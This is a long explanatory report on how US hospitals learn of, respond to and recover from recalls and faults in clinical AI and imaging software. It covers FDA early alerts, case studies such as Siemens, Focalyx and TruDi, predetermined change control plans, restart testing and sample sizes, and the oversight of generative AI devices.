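Ren et al. and Lee et al. both asked whether manufacturers are more likely to recall devices that lack clinical evidence. If they are, a hospital could treat the lack of a study as a warning sign when choosing a tool.

In the newer study, manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents didn't make clear whether there had been a study. These percentages suggest a strong link between clinical studies and recalls, but devices without studies may differ in other ways, such as including more hardware. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model,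 runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so missing information could go with a slightly lower risk of recall or with more than three times the risk.

Their summary nevertheless reports an increased likelihood of recall, because they had decided to count any result with at least an 80% probability of being above 1, which is a lenient standard. For a typical imaging device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study (plausible range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%).

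Lee and colleagues found a clearer link. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, which was the strongest predictor in the newer study. They also defined validation more broadly, counting tests on old patient data.

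The link between testing and recalls is plausible but may be small, and neither study can show whether better testing would prevent recalls. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three cleared devices have had the most demanding kind of test, one that measures patient outcomes. Three is too few to compare with the rest.

A lack of recalls is also weak evidence that a supplier is safe. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too early. The gap could also arise because large companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle recalls. A small supplier may have no recalls only because nobody is looking for problems.

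### Early alerts

For years, the FDA usually waited until it had classified a recall before announcing it, so hospitals that relied on its announcements could learn about a dangerous device long after the manufacturer had begun to act. On 21 November 2024, the agency began publishing "early alerts" in a pilot programme (Gonzalez and Walsh, 2025, *How Early is Too Early?*). According to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, the FDA can issue an early alert before it has finished evaluating the problem or decided whether it warrants a recall. Moura (2025) reports in *FDA accelerates medical device safety alerts to reach public within days* that these alerts can appear within days of the manufacturer's message to customers, whereas formal classification could take months.

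The pilot was of little use for most clinical AI because it covered cardiovascular, gastrorenal, general hospital, obstetric and gynaecological, and urology devices, while 692 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied were in radiology. On 29 September 2025, after 17 alerts, the FDA extended it to potentially high-risk corrections and removals of all medical devices.

The FDA's news log, *CDRH New* (2026), shows roughly how much time an early alert saves. The FDA published an early alert about GE HealthCare's patient-monitoring software on 21 August 2026 and had listed the issue as a correction by 3 September, 13 days later. The gap was 16 days for a ResMed ventilator and 19 days for a Medtronic capsule device. Two or three weeks is a useful head start for a hospital that missed the manufacturer's own message.

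Few early alerts concern software, however. The log lists at least 26 early alerts between the start of June and 24 September 2026, mostly about catheters, ventilators and kits of surgical supplies, and only the GE HealthCare alert has software in its title. The programme also covers only problems that the FDA considers potentially high-risk, so a sepsis alert tool that has slowly become less accurate might never qualify.

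An early alert is a good reason to investigate at once, but not always to switch a tool off. The FDA publishes early alerts before it has complete information, and the problem may affect a version the hospital doesn't have. The analyst should first compare the version number in the alert with the hospital's, which takes minutes. The clinical owner can then decide, under the hospital's own rules, whether to pause the tool.

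### Faults outside the recall system

These rules don't apply to software that isn't a medical device. If a note-writing assistant that only drafts text starts to leave out patients' allergies, device law doesn't require its vendor to report the fault or tell other hospitals, and Part 803 doesn't require hospitals that use the tool to report injuries. The FDA can't classify the problem or order anyone to stop. The recall rules are also a poor fit for a model a hospital has built for itself, even if it is a device, because Part 7 defines a recall as the removal or correction of a marketed product.

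Congress gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of the agency's 2026 budget to report any changes to the law it needs to oversee the safety and performance of AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The request covers only devices, so the report is unlikely to help a hospital with a faulty note-writing assistant.

In August 2026, ECRI expanded its reporting network so that health care providers can report risks related to AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). This could be particularly valuable for tools that aren't medical devices, and for near misses that hospitals don't have to report to anyone. If three hospitals each see one odd error in the same product, none of them has much evidence, but an organisation that receives all three reports might recognise a fault.

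ECRI can't make a vendor fix a product or a hospital stop using it, and its network will find patterns only if many hospitals contribute. A report to ECRI doesn't replace the reports that Part 803 requires. A hospital that wants other customers of a non-device tool to hear about a fault the same day still depends on the vendor and on what its contracts require.

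## Imaging and surgical software that was recalled or removed

Between 2023 and 2025, several manufacturers removed imaging or surgical programs from hospitals or told staff to stop using parts of them. The known problem was usually in ordinary software or the product's legal status, though in rare cases it may have been in the AI. A recall of a faulty AI device would probably follow the same process, because manufacturers send the same kind of letter and the FDA uses the same public lists.

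### Siemens and three uncleared brain-scan applications

On 19 December 2025, Siemens began removing three applications that analyse CT scans of the brain from its NAEOTOM Alpha scanners because they lacked FDA clearance. RegDataLab's *Z-1240-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026), a copy of the FDA's entry, lists 88 units in the United States, Canada, Costa Rica, India and Israel. Siemens did the same on the Alpha.Pro model, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1242-2026* (2026), and on two SOMATOM X.ceed scanners, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1239-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026).

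The applications were called Brain Quantification, Vessel Hyperdensities and ASPECTS. ASPECTS is named after a standard ten-point score of how much of the brain a stroke has already damaged. A doctor starts at ten and subtracts a point for each of ten regions that looks abnormal. A low score can influence whether the team tries to remove the clot. Siemens Healthineers' user guide, *syngo.CT ASPECTS* (2025), says the application uses the average density of each region on a scan taken without contrast dye, and tells users to review the automatic measurements.

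It is unclear how much of this was AI. Comparing densities is ordinary arithmetic, but the software may have used AI to find the regions. Siemens Healthineers says a related product divides the brain into regions based on scans from earlier stroke patients, which could mean that the software learned from data. The recall didn't depend on whether the software used AI, since the only reason given was the missing clearance.

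The lack of clearance is a legal fault, and the recall entries list no wrong results or injured patients. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that Siemens had put a related application, which looks for bleeding in the brain, through the same clearance process. The recall entries do not explain how the other three reached customers without clearance.

A missing clearance still matters to a hospital, because the FDA had not reviewed the evidence that the applications worked. But it is a weak reason to call back every stroke patient. A reasonable response would be for radiologists to score scans by eye, and for someone to review any case where the application's score had affected treatment and a radiologist had disagreed with it.

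The hospital lost three measurements but kept its scanner, which is much better than taking the whole machine out of use. The FDA classified the removal as Class II, the middle level of severity, and listed it as ongoing in February 2026.

The rules on which software needs FDA clearance may also change. In September 2026, the FDA listed a Federal Register notice about exempting radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification, the step Siemens had missed. Such an exemption would cover the bleeding detector and might cover some software like the three applications. A tool that a hospital had to remove one year could then be lawful the next without any change to the software.

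### Focalyx Fusion and Windows 10

Four days after Siemens acted, the much smaller company behind Focalyx Fusion advised its customers to stop using the product altogether. Doctors use it to guide prostate procedures, including biopsies, in which they take tissue samples with a needle to look for cancer. Fusion systems generally lay an earlier MRI scan over a live ultrasound picture so the doctor can aim at a suspicious spot that is hard to see on ultrasound alone.

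The recalled product's accessories might not work properly with Windows 10, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1243-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026). Focalyx warned that this could harm patients during a biopsy or delay their treatment. On 23 December 2025, it recommended that users stop using the product until it had passed verification on Windows 11. The recall covered 18 units running versions 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1243-2026* (2026) lists them in New York, Massachusetts, Florida, Spain, Venezuela and the Dominican Republic.

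This was a fault in ordinary software, and nothing in the description suggests that AI was involved. The same thing could easily happen to an AI product, since most of them run on a standard operating system that the hospital's IT department maintains. IT staff might try to fix the problem themselves by upgrading the computer to Windows 11, but the software had not yet passed its tests on that system.

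Stopping use of the software also causes some of the harm that Focalyx was trying to prevent. Clinics with a second fusion system could switch to it. Clinics without one had to choose between using ultrasound alone, which may miss the suspicious spot, and postponing the biopsy, which delays a possible cancer diagnosis. The recall was still ongoing in February 2026.

### Seven weeks before the public list caught up

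The FDA publishes recalls in a weekly enforcement report. The report of 11 February 2026 listed a recall that Siemens had begun 54 days earlier and one that Focalyx had begun 50 days earlier.

A recall begins when the manufacturer first tells its customers or the public, so customers should have heard much sooner. But if the notice went to someone who had left, and the hospital relied on the weekly report instead, it would have learned of the recall seven weeks late. In that time, a clinic doing four fusion biopsies a week would have done about 28 with software its maker had advised it not to use.

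The FDA's searchable database can be slightly faster than the weekly report. Vortex Surgical, which makes instruments for eye surgery, began a recall on 16 December 2025. The recall appeared in the database on 4 February, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Vortex Surgical* (2026), and a related product appeared in the weekly report on 11 February, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1251-2026* (2026). If the FDA handled the Siemens and Focalyx recalls the same way, a hospital that checked the database would have learned of them a week earlier, but still about six weeks after they began.

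Early alerts, which cover only potentially high-risk problems, probably wouldn't have helped. None of the dozen early alerts that the FDA listed between 25 September and 25 November 2026 mentioned software in its title.

The public list is therefore useful mainly for catching notices that didn't reach the right person. Once a month, someone can check the hospital's inventory, including version and serial numbers, against the list and call the manufacturer about any match.

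### TruDi and the argument over AI

Sinus surgeons work very close to the eyes, the brain and the arteries that supply it. The TruDi Navigation System displays the position of an instrument's tip inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the system. The software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

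Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* says that the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in about three years before this change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly when the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain leaked through one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

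Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries.

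Integra is right that these reports can't establish a cause. They often lack detail, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The comparison also doesn't account for how often surgeons used the system. Reports rose ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years). If surgeons also did nine times as many operations with TruDi after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. That is possible, since the product was new in the first period. Knowing how many operations used TruDi each year would make the argument much easier to settle.

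The same surgeon performed both operations that led to lawsuits, which makes it harder to separate the software's effect from other factors in the operating room. Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi, according to federal payment records. The payments don't show that he did anything wrong. But a surgeon is often the only person who can tell that a navigation system is inaccurate, so a hospital should know whom the maker pays, and someone without such ties should decide whether to keep using the device.

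Acclarent recalled part of its TruDi Navigation System in 2023. When surgeons used certain curettes (scraping instruments) with version 2.3.1 of the software, the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the possible consequences as longer surgery, a leak of brain fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. On 21 September 2023, Acclarent mailed customers a notice asking them to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had version 2.3.2. It also asked them not to return the curettes, to forward the notice to colleagues and to post a copy where staff would see it. Hospitals could keep using the system with other instruments.

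The FDA gives the cause as a "software design change" and does not mention AI. The wording suggests that an update introduced the error. Locating an instrument's tip normally relies on sensors and geometry, so the faulty part was probably ordinary software. TruDi had also displayed instruments incorrectly before it had any AI. In March 2019, Acclarent began recalling three lots of suction instruments because calibration errors made their tips appear at the wrong angle, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0826-2020* (2020).

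The 2023 recall probably doesn't explain the strokes. Both happened before it, in operations where the surgeon used a balloon to widen a sinus opening, and the recall concerned a scraping tool. The courts must decide whether AI played any part in the strokes, and both cases were still open when Reuters published its investigation. The AI Incident Database (2026), which records reported harms from AI, dates the first operation to 23 June 2022 and the Reuters investigation to 9 February 2026, so anyone who relied on the news waited more than three and a half years to learn of a possible problem.

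Hospitals may find it hard to work out which company to call about TruDi. Acclarent has told the courts that it only distributed the system and did not design or make it. The FDA names Acclarent as the recalling firm, but another company, Biosense Webster, originally applied for the system's clearance. The FDA still lists the recall as open, and the email address for replies is at Johnson & Johnson, which no longer owns Acclarent. A hospital relying on the old notice should contact Integra too.

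### The FDA's 2022 letter on stroke software

In 2022 the FDA warned hospitals about a problem with how they used stroke-imaging software, but it didn't remove any products. These products, many of which use AI, look for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and flag suspicious scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner. They don't make a diagnosis or take any scan out of the queue.

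In a letter of 11 April 2022, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA told health care providers that some of them might not know what the software was for. A doctor who sees no flag could wrongly conclude that there is no blockage. The FDA advised providers never to use the software in place of a physician's reading, and to check which arteries their product covers, because some products don't cover all of them. In July 2023 it added a study of how such software performs in practice, but didn't change its advice.

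The FDA's letter described misuse, so there was no faulty version to withdraw. Switching the software off would have stopped doctors from assuming a scan was clear because it hadn't been flagged, but patients whose scans were correctly flagged would have waited longer, and brain tissue dies quickly without blood. A warning seems the better choice where a radiologist reads every scan soon after it arrives. A warning offers less protection at night, when a tired stroke team may act on the flags before anyone has read the scans. The letter covered this whole type of software, so a hospital couldn't use it to judge whether its own product was worse than others.

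A hospital can check whether its staff are treating a missing flag as an all-clear. It can review a few months of confirmed blockages and compare how long patients waited for treatment when the software flagged the scan and when it didn't. Some difference is normal, because flagged scans go to the front of the queue. If unflagged patients waited hours longer than the queue can explain, or went home untreated, staff are probably making this mistake.

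### Partial stops and suspected AI errors

Several other manufacturers kept their product in use and addressed a single fault. In September 2025, the German company MedicalCommunications told users of an image-management program to stop using its freeform measurement function, because the measured area could be smaller than the real one. The FDA attributes the error to software design. An instruction like this is hard to enforce, since the button stays on the screen and a locum doctor may never see the email. The hospital's IT staff should hide the function if they can.

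The same month, Surgical Theater began recalling planning software that overlays scans. The layers could become misaligned if a user rotated an image by a large amount, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0325-2026* (2025). The description again fits an ordinary geometric error.

Medtronic's recall of its StealthStation S8 surgical navigation software was far larger, covering 2,109 devices in the United States. It began on 27 September 2023, six days after the TruDi recall. The FDA classified it as Class I but stressed in *Medtronic Navigation Inc. Recalls StealthStation S8 Application Version 2.0 and 2.0.1* that it was a correction, not a removal. In the notice's title, the FDA calls the fault a "software glitch" and does not mention AI.

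Doctors use DermaSensor, an AI device, to help assess skin lesions that might be cancer. Its maker began a recall on 13 October 2025 because the device might give incorrect results or delay a referral. RecallCheck's *DermaSensor* lists only 9 affected units out of 343. A flaw in the algorithm would presumably affect every unit with the same software version, so a defect in individual devices is the more likely explanation.

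Sonio Detect uses AI to help analyse fetal ultrasound images. In June 2025, someone reported to the FDA that its algorithm was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts, according to Reuters, but did not claim that any patient had been harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

One report can't show how often the software makes this mistake. A hospital that uses it could find out in a few days by asking an experienced sonographer to check the labels on a few hundred stored images. It shouldn't assume the FDA will check first. The agency's unit for testing imaging AI had about 40 people in early 2025 and then lost about 15 of them, current and former staff told Reuters. A spokesperson for the health department said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as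 to any other product and is still recruiting.

AI errors may be rare in recall records partly because they are harder to prove. An ordinary bug tends to reappear under the same conditions, such as a large rotation, so the manufacturer can reproduce and fix it. An AI model might mislabel one image in fifty with no obvious pattern, and no single clinician sees enough of the errors to be sure. Of the 1,401 reports that Reuters counted for devices on the FDA's AI list between 2021 and October 2025, at least 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming, but that count doesn't distinguish bad models from bad screen layouts. AI errors may also be rare in the records because the AI in these products fails less often than the parts around it.

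### Who acted first and how soon the public could know

The table shows who acted in each case and when the FDA published something. Days are counted from the start of the manufacturer's action or from the FDA's own letter.

| Case | Faulty part | Who acted first | What it meant for hospitals | Days until the FDA published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens brain-CT applications | None shown; clearance missing | Siemens | Lose three applications, keep the scanner | 54, in the weekly report |
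| Focalyx Fusion | Ordinary software | Focalyx | Stop using the product until verified on Windows 11 | 50, in the weekly report |
| TruDi with certain curettes | Probably ordinary software | Acclarent | Stop using those curettes with it until the update | 29, in the database |
| Stroke-imaging software | How people used it | FDA | Keep using it, and read every scan | 0 |

The TruDi recall reached the weekly report 12 days after the database (RegDataLab, *Z-0127-2024 Class II Ongoing*, 2023). Surgical Theater's recall took 38 days to appear in the database (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Surgical Theater*, 2025). Two recalls from the summer of 2026 were somewhat quicker, taking 25 days for Philips CT software (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Philips Brilliance*, 2026) and 30 for a surgical robot (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Versius Surgical System US*, 2026), but two are too few to show that the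 FDA has sped up. The longest delay was for the TruDi suction instruments, which reached the weekly report 329 days after Acclarent began to recall them.

None of these figures includes the time the manufacturer took to decide to act.

A manufacturer acted first in all of the recalls, which is to be expected because the FDA creates an entry in its recall database when a firm starts a correction or removal. If a hospital or screening programme stops using an imaging AI because it misses too many cancers, the decision isn't entered in the database, and a US hospital has no duty to report it unless the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA's recall data therefore don't show how often hospitals withdraw imaging AI on their own judgement. A hospital with doubts about a product should ask other customers whether they have stopped using it.

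## Changing the software and returning it to use

Hospitals that stopped using certain curettes with the TruDi system in 2023 could use them again once they had version 2.3.2 of the software. Acclarent supplied the new version, but each hospital decided when its surgeons would resume using the curettes. For most repairs to clinical AI, the manufacturer likewise changes the software and the hospital decides whether to turn it back on.

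### When a change needs a new FDA submission

The FDA authorises a particular device for a particular use, and a manufacturer may have to return to the agency before changing either. For devices with 510(k) clearance, federal rules require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use changes in a major way. A similar rule covers devices that went through premarket approval, the more demanding route for high-risk devices. The manufacturer first judges whether a change requires a submission. A small bug fix that only makes the software do what the FDA cleared it to do usually doesn't, but retraining a model often does because it can change every patient's score.

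This is awkward for AI because the obvious remedy for a model that has lost accuracy is to retrain it on data from newer patients. Congress addressed the problem in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) along with a device. The plan sets out changes that the manufacturer may make later without a new submission. It is optional and can cover any type of device. The FDA had authorised a few plans before the law existed, the first as early as 2020, according to Covington.

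FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a January 2025 webinar, explains the three parts the agency wants in a predetermined change control plan for an AI device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends the same three parts. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, calls the December 2024 version "initial guidance", but the FDA had already issued it as final.

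- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it must reach. It also says whether the change will be automatic or manual, and whether it will go to every customer or differ from site to site. The FDA advises manufacturers to list only a few specific changes that they can test.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will make each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
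- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, against the device with no changes at all.

Comparing each update with the unchanged device prevents a slow decline in accuracy. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous update, ten updates could lower a model's accuracy by ten points without any of them failing.

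### Retraining a stroke detector

Suppose a manufacturer has clearance for software that flags suspected blockages in the brain's large arteries on adults' CT scans. The software flags 88% of blockages (its sensitivity) and leaves 91% of patients without a blockage unflagged (its specificity). The FDA has authorised a plan that lets the manufacturer retrain the model, provided sensitivity doesn't fall and specificity stays at 90% or above. The plan also names a second make of scanner and a separate performance claim for patients over 80. The example is invented, but the changes in the table are of kinds that the FDA described as suitable or unsuitable for a plan.

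| Change | Inside the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on newer CT scans from similar patients, and pass every test | Yes | Same kind of input and same use |
| Accept CT scans from the second make of scanner | Yes, if it passes | The plan names it as a new source of the same input |
| Add the claim for patients over 80 | Yes, if it passes | They already belong to the cleared population |
| Retrain, but specificity falls to 89% | No | It misses a pass mark |
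| Read MRI scans too | No | The plan doesn't mention this new type of input |
| Read children's scans | No | The clearance covers only adults |
| Rule out a stroke without a radiologist | No | It changes the intended use |

The fourth row could block an update that many stroke teams would happily accept. Suppose that retraining raised sensitivity from 88% to 92% while specificity fell from 91% to 89%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have a blockage, the new version would find four more blockages and raise 18 more false flags. The manufacturer couldn't release that version under this plan. It also couldn't lower the pass mark after seeing the result, because a change to the plan itself generally needs a new submission.

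The agency gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure. The system's plan allowed retraining for speed if accuracy did not fall, so a version that processed images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy needed no new submission. A version for a different dose of the accompanying imaging drug required a new submission because the plan didn't include that change.

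A plan is therefore useful after a fault only if the manufacturer foresaw the repair. Adding a plan to a device already on the market generally takes a new submission, so manufacturers can't do it quickly.

### Failed updates, rollback and notice to users

If an update misses its performance targets, or the manufacturer departs from the methods in the plan, the plan no longer covers the update. The manufacturer must then assess it under the ordinary rules, and the FDA expects most such updates to need a new submission before release.

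An update can also pass every test and then perform poorly in hospitals. A plan's update procedures should therefore include a way to roll back the update, messages to users, and signals that call for closer monitoring, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance leaves the details to each manufacturer, so a hospital should ask how long a rollback takes and who can start one.

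A rollback also has to restore the old version's settings. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needs much higher alert thresholds than the original, so a hospital that returned to the original but kept the newer threshold would suppress many of its alerts. The old version may also fail on new data, such as when the laboratory has changed how it reports a result since the hospital last used that version.

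The FDA recommends that a device's labelling state that it has an authorised plan. After each change, the labelling should describe what changed, how the manufacturer tested it, how well the device now performs and how users will hear about changes. The public summary of the device's clearance, which a hospital can read before buying, should list the planned changes and the tests they must pass. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, though the agency can require particular labelling for a particular device. A manufacturer might also meet the recommendation with a version history that ward staff never read. Hospitals therefore still need a contract that gives them advance notice of updates.

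### What a hospital may change itself

A PCCP authorizes the manufacturer, not the hospital, to change the software. It gives a hospital no permission to retrain its own copy of the stroke detector, even if the hospital follows the protocol exactly. The manufacturer could include retraining at each site in its plan, but it would remain responsible for the result. Site-by-site changes also make faults harder to compare, because two hospitals with the same product would be running different models.

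Changing an alert threshold is ordinary use if the manufacturer's instructions allow it. The hospital should still test the new setting on past patients and have the clinical owner approve it. Raising the threshold is a poor response to a broken data feed. On the night the blood units changed, a higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts while the model kept calculating wrong scores.

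A hospital may also refuse an update if its contract and the vendor's hosting arrangement allow it. An authorised plan permits the manufacturer to release a change without a new submission, but doesn't oblige anyone to install it. Refusing is sensible when the update performs badly on local patients. But if the update corrects a known danger, the hospital should install it or leave the tool off.

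Staying on an old version for a few weeks is usually safer than installing an update that nobody has checked locally. The risk grows over the years, because the vendor may stop fixing security holes and the hospital's patients may come to differ from those in the model's training data. The model owner should set a date to review the decision.

Under US device rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use takes on a manufacturer's duties. Hiding an alert on one ward is configuration, but retraining the model or adding code that alters its scores could make the hospital responsible for the testing, reporting and FDA submissions that the original manufacturer used to handle. It is unclear how strictly the FDA would apply this to a hospital that changes a model only for its own patients. Before making such a change, a hospital should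 get the manufacturer's written agreement and its own legal advice, and keep the tool off in the meantime.

### Five steps from pause to full return

After the manufacturer fixes the software, the hospital has to check that it works on the hospital's own patients and data feeds, even if it works elsewhere. The table gives a restart procedure for the sepsis alert. It follows the earlier authority table, under which both owners must agree to a restart. The hospital should record the name and job title of the person who approves each step.

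| Step | Evidence needed to pass it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | The team can reproduce the fault, and it explains the wrong scores on record | Model owner |
| Test the fix on stored local data | The tool meets pass marks that the clinical owner set beforehand | Model owner |
| Run in silent mode | Live scores match recalculated ones, and the alert rate is close to normal | Both owners, plus the committee chair if a patient came to harm or the pause lasted over 72 hours |
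| Return to one or two wards | Alerts reach the right staff, and the fault doesn't recur | Both owners |
| Return to all wards | Alert rates stay normal for two weeks | Clinical owner, who can then end any extra checks |

How long this takes depends on the fault. For the changed blood units, the laboratory corrects the units, the analyst recalculates the night's scores, and the owners watch live scores for an hour with the alert still off. They then switch it on for one ward, followed by the rest. The alert could be back on every ward within a morning, although the two-week check on alert rates would still have to follow. A retrained model needs weeks of testing before it returns to the wards, because any of its scores might have changed.

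Sometimes nobody finds the cause. Keeping a useful tool off forever for that reason would be a mistake, but the hospital should ask for more evidence at the later steps, such as a longer silent run that includes whatever conditions set off the fault. It should also keep the fallback workflow ready, because a fault that went away without explanation can come back.

The pass marks for a fix have to be set before it is tested. By the time the fix arrives, ward staff are usually tired of screening by hand and the vendor is keen to be back in service, so they can easily decide that 79% is close enough to 85%.

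### How many patients the test needs

Suppose the repaired sepsis alert should catch 85% of cases and the hospital wants to estimate its sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives:

cases needed = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 196

Only patients who really have sepsis count towards the 196. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital needs 196 ÷ 0.05 = 3,920 patients. At 300 admissions a week, it would take about 13 weeks to collect them. The required number depends heavily on the margin of error:

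| Margin of error | Sepsis cases | Patients, if 5% have sepsis | Weeks at 300 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | 980 | 3 |
| 5 points | 196 | 3,920 | 13 |
| 3 points | 545 | 10,900 | 36 |

Waiting 13 weeks in silent mode would harm patients. This hospital has about 15 sepsis cases a week, and a working alert would catch about 13 of them. If staff without the alert missed one in ten of those, as in the earlier invented example, they would miss about 17 patients over the 13 weeks.

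This is the main reason to test on past records first. Two years of records at this hospital would cover 31,200 patients and about 1,560 sepsis cases, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 2 percentage points. Once the data are ready, a computer can score them overnight. No patient is at risk, and the analyst can rerun the test after every attempted fix. The test must exclude any records the vendor used to retrain the model, or the result will look better than it should.

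Even so, a good result on past records can be badly misleading. On the night of the changed blood units, the sepsis model would have passed a test on last year's records while it was misfiring on the wards, because the fault was in that evening's data feed. Stored records are also tidier than live ones. A blood result that reached the model two hours late may be stored under the time the nurse took the sample, so the test gives the model the result earlier than it would have had it on the ward. The tool's own alerts may also have influenced which past patients count as having had sepsis. And a test on past records doesn't show whether an alert reaches the right pager.

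A short silent run catches most technical problems. Its purpose is to compare each live score with the score the analyst calculates from the record afterwards. Every patient counts towards this comparison, with or without sepsis, so a broken feed should show up within hours. Two weeks would include about 600 patients but only 30 with sepsis, so the estimate of sensitivity would be accurate only to within about 13 percentage points. That hardly matters if the stored data have already supplied a good estimate.

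Neither test gives much information about small groups of patients. If one sepsis patient in 20 is on dialysis, the 196 cases would include about ten dialysis patients, and an estimate for that group could be off by 22 points or more. If the software fault affected dialysis patients, the hospital should search several years of records specifically for them.

### Tools whose underlying model can change

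This procedure relies on the tool staying the same after the hospital tests it. A note-writing assistant might pass every step and then start leaving out allergies a month later because the company that runs its language model updated the model. If that company has withdrawn the old version, the vendor cannot restore it.

The FDA raised this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. A device can change because its manufacturer updates it, because the model keeps changing in use, or because another company changes the underlying model. The possible controls range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA asks which control should apply to which changes but doesn't answer.

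PCCPs fit these tools poorly. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a stroke detector on more CT scans, but it can't easily describe in advance how another company will change a language model. Even the manufacturer's own changes to prompts, guardrails or the documents the tool searches may be hard to specify, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes. The paper's alternative is to test the finished device before it goes on sale and repeat the same tests after each change, using the first results as a baseline.

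Repeating the tests after a change only works if the manufacturer knows about the change. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the consultancy's 2024 proposal to the FDA to rerun a fixed test every night, to detect when a cloud company changes its model without notice. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but the idea is sound and cheap enough for a hospital to copy, even for note-writing software that isn't a medical device. A hospital could keep 100 scripted consultations and run them through its assistant each week. If a new error affected 3% of notes, each run would have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Someone would still have to read the notes, and because these tools can write a different note each time, staff should rerun the test after one odd result before deciding whether to pause the tool.

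Innolitics also advises manufacturers to negotiate *version pinning*, which keeps a product on a named version of the underlying model until the manufacturer chooses to switch. The hospital can then test a stable version, but only while the model's owner keeps it running.

A product's design can also limit the damage. The consultancy Innolitics describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a product that talks with the patient while a fixed protocol runs underneath. A change to the language model could therefore garble the conversation but shouldn't alter the protocol. Innolitics counts UpDoc as a cleared device with a language-model function, although the Congressional Research Service found no authorised device that used generative AI.

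The discussion paper also raises the possibility of voluntary master files, in which the company behind a language model could confidentially give the FDA details such as known failures and commitments to announce updates. A file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's manufacturer would still have to show that the finished product is safe. According to Innolitics, the paper acknowledges that model companies have limited incentive to disclose this information.

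### Comments on the FDA's paper and what comes next

For hospitals, the most important idea in the paper may be that the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one frozen version while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. That is true, but monitoring catches these failures only after they have affected patients. The exchange is reasonable only where someone is clearly responsible for watching the tool and can stop it quickly. It may not happen, though. Lenz writes that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

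The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, as Vaidya reports. Some of the industry agrees, at least in principle. ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, has asked for manufacturer accountability and PCCPs, among other things (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The group also wants the FDA to compare a tool with the care patients would realistically get without it, which in some rural areas means months of waiting or no care. A restart decision should use the same comparison, though it favours the tool less in a hospital, where the alternative is usually a nurse with a screening form.

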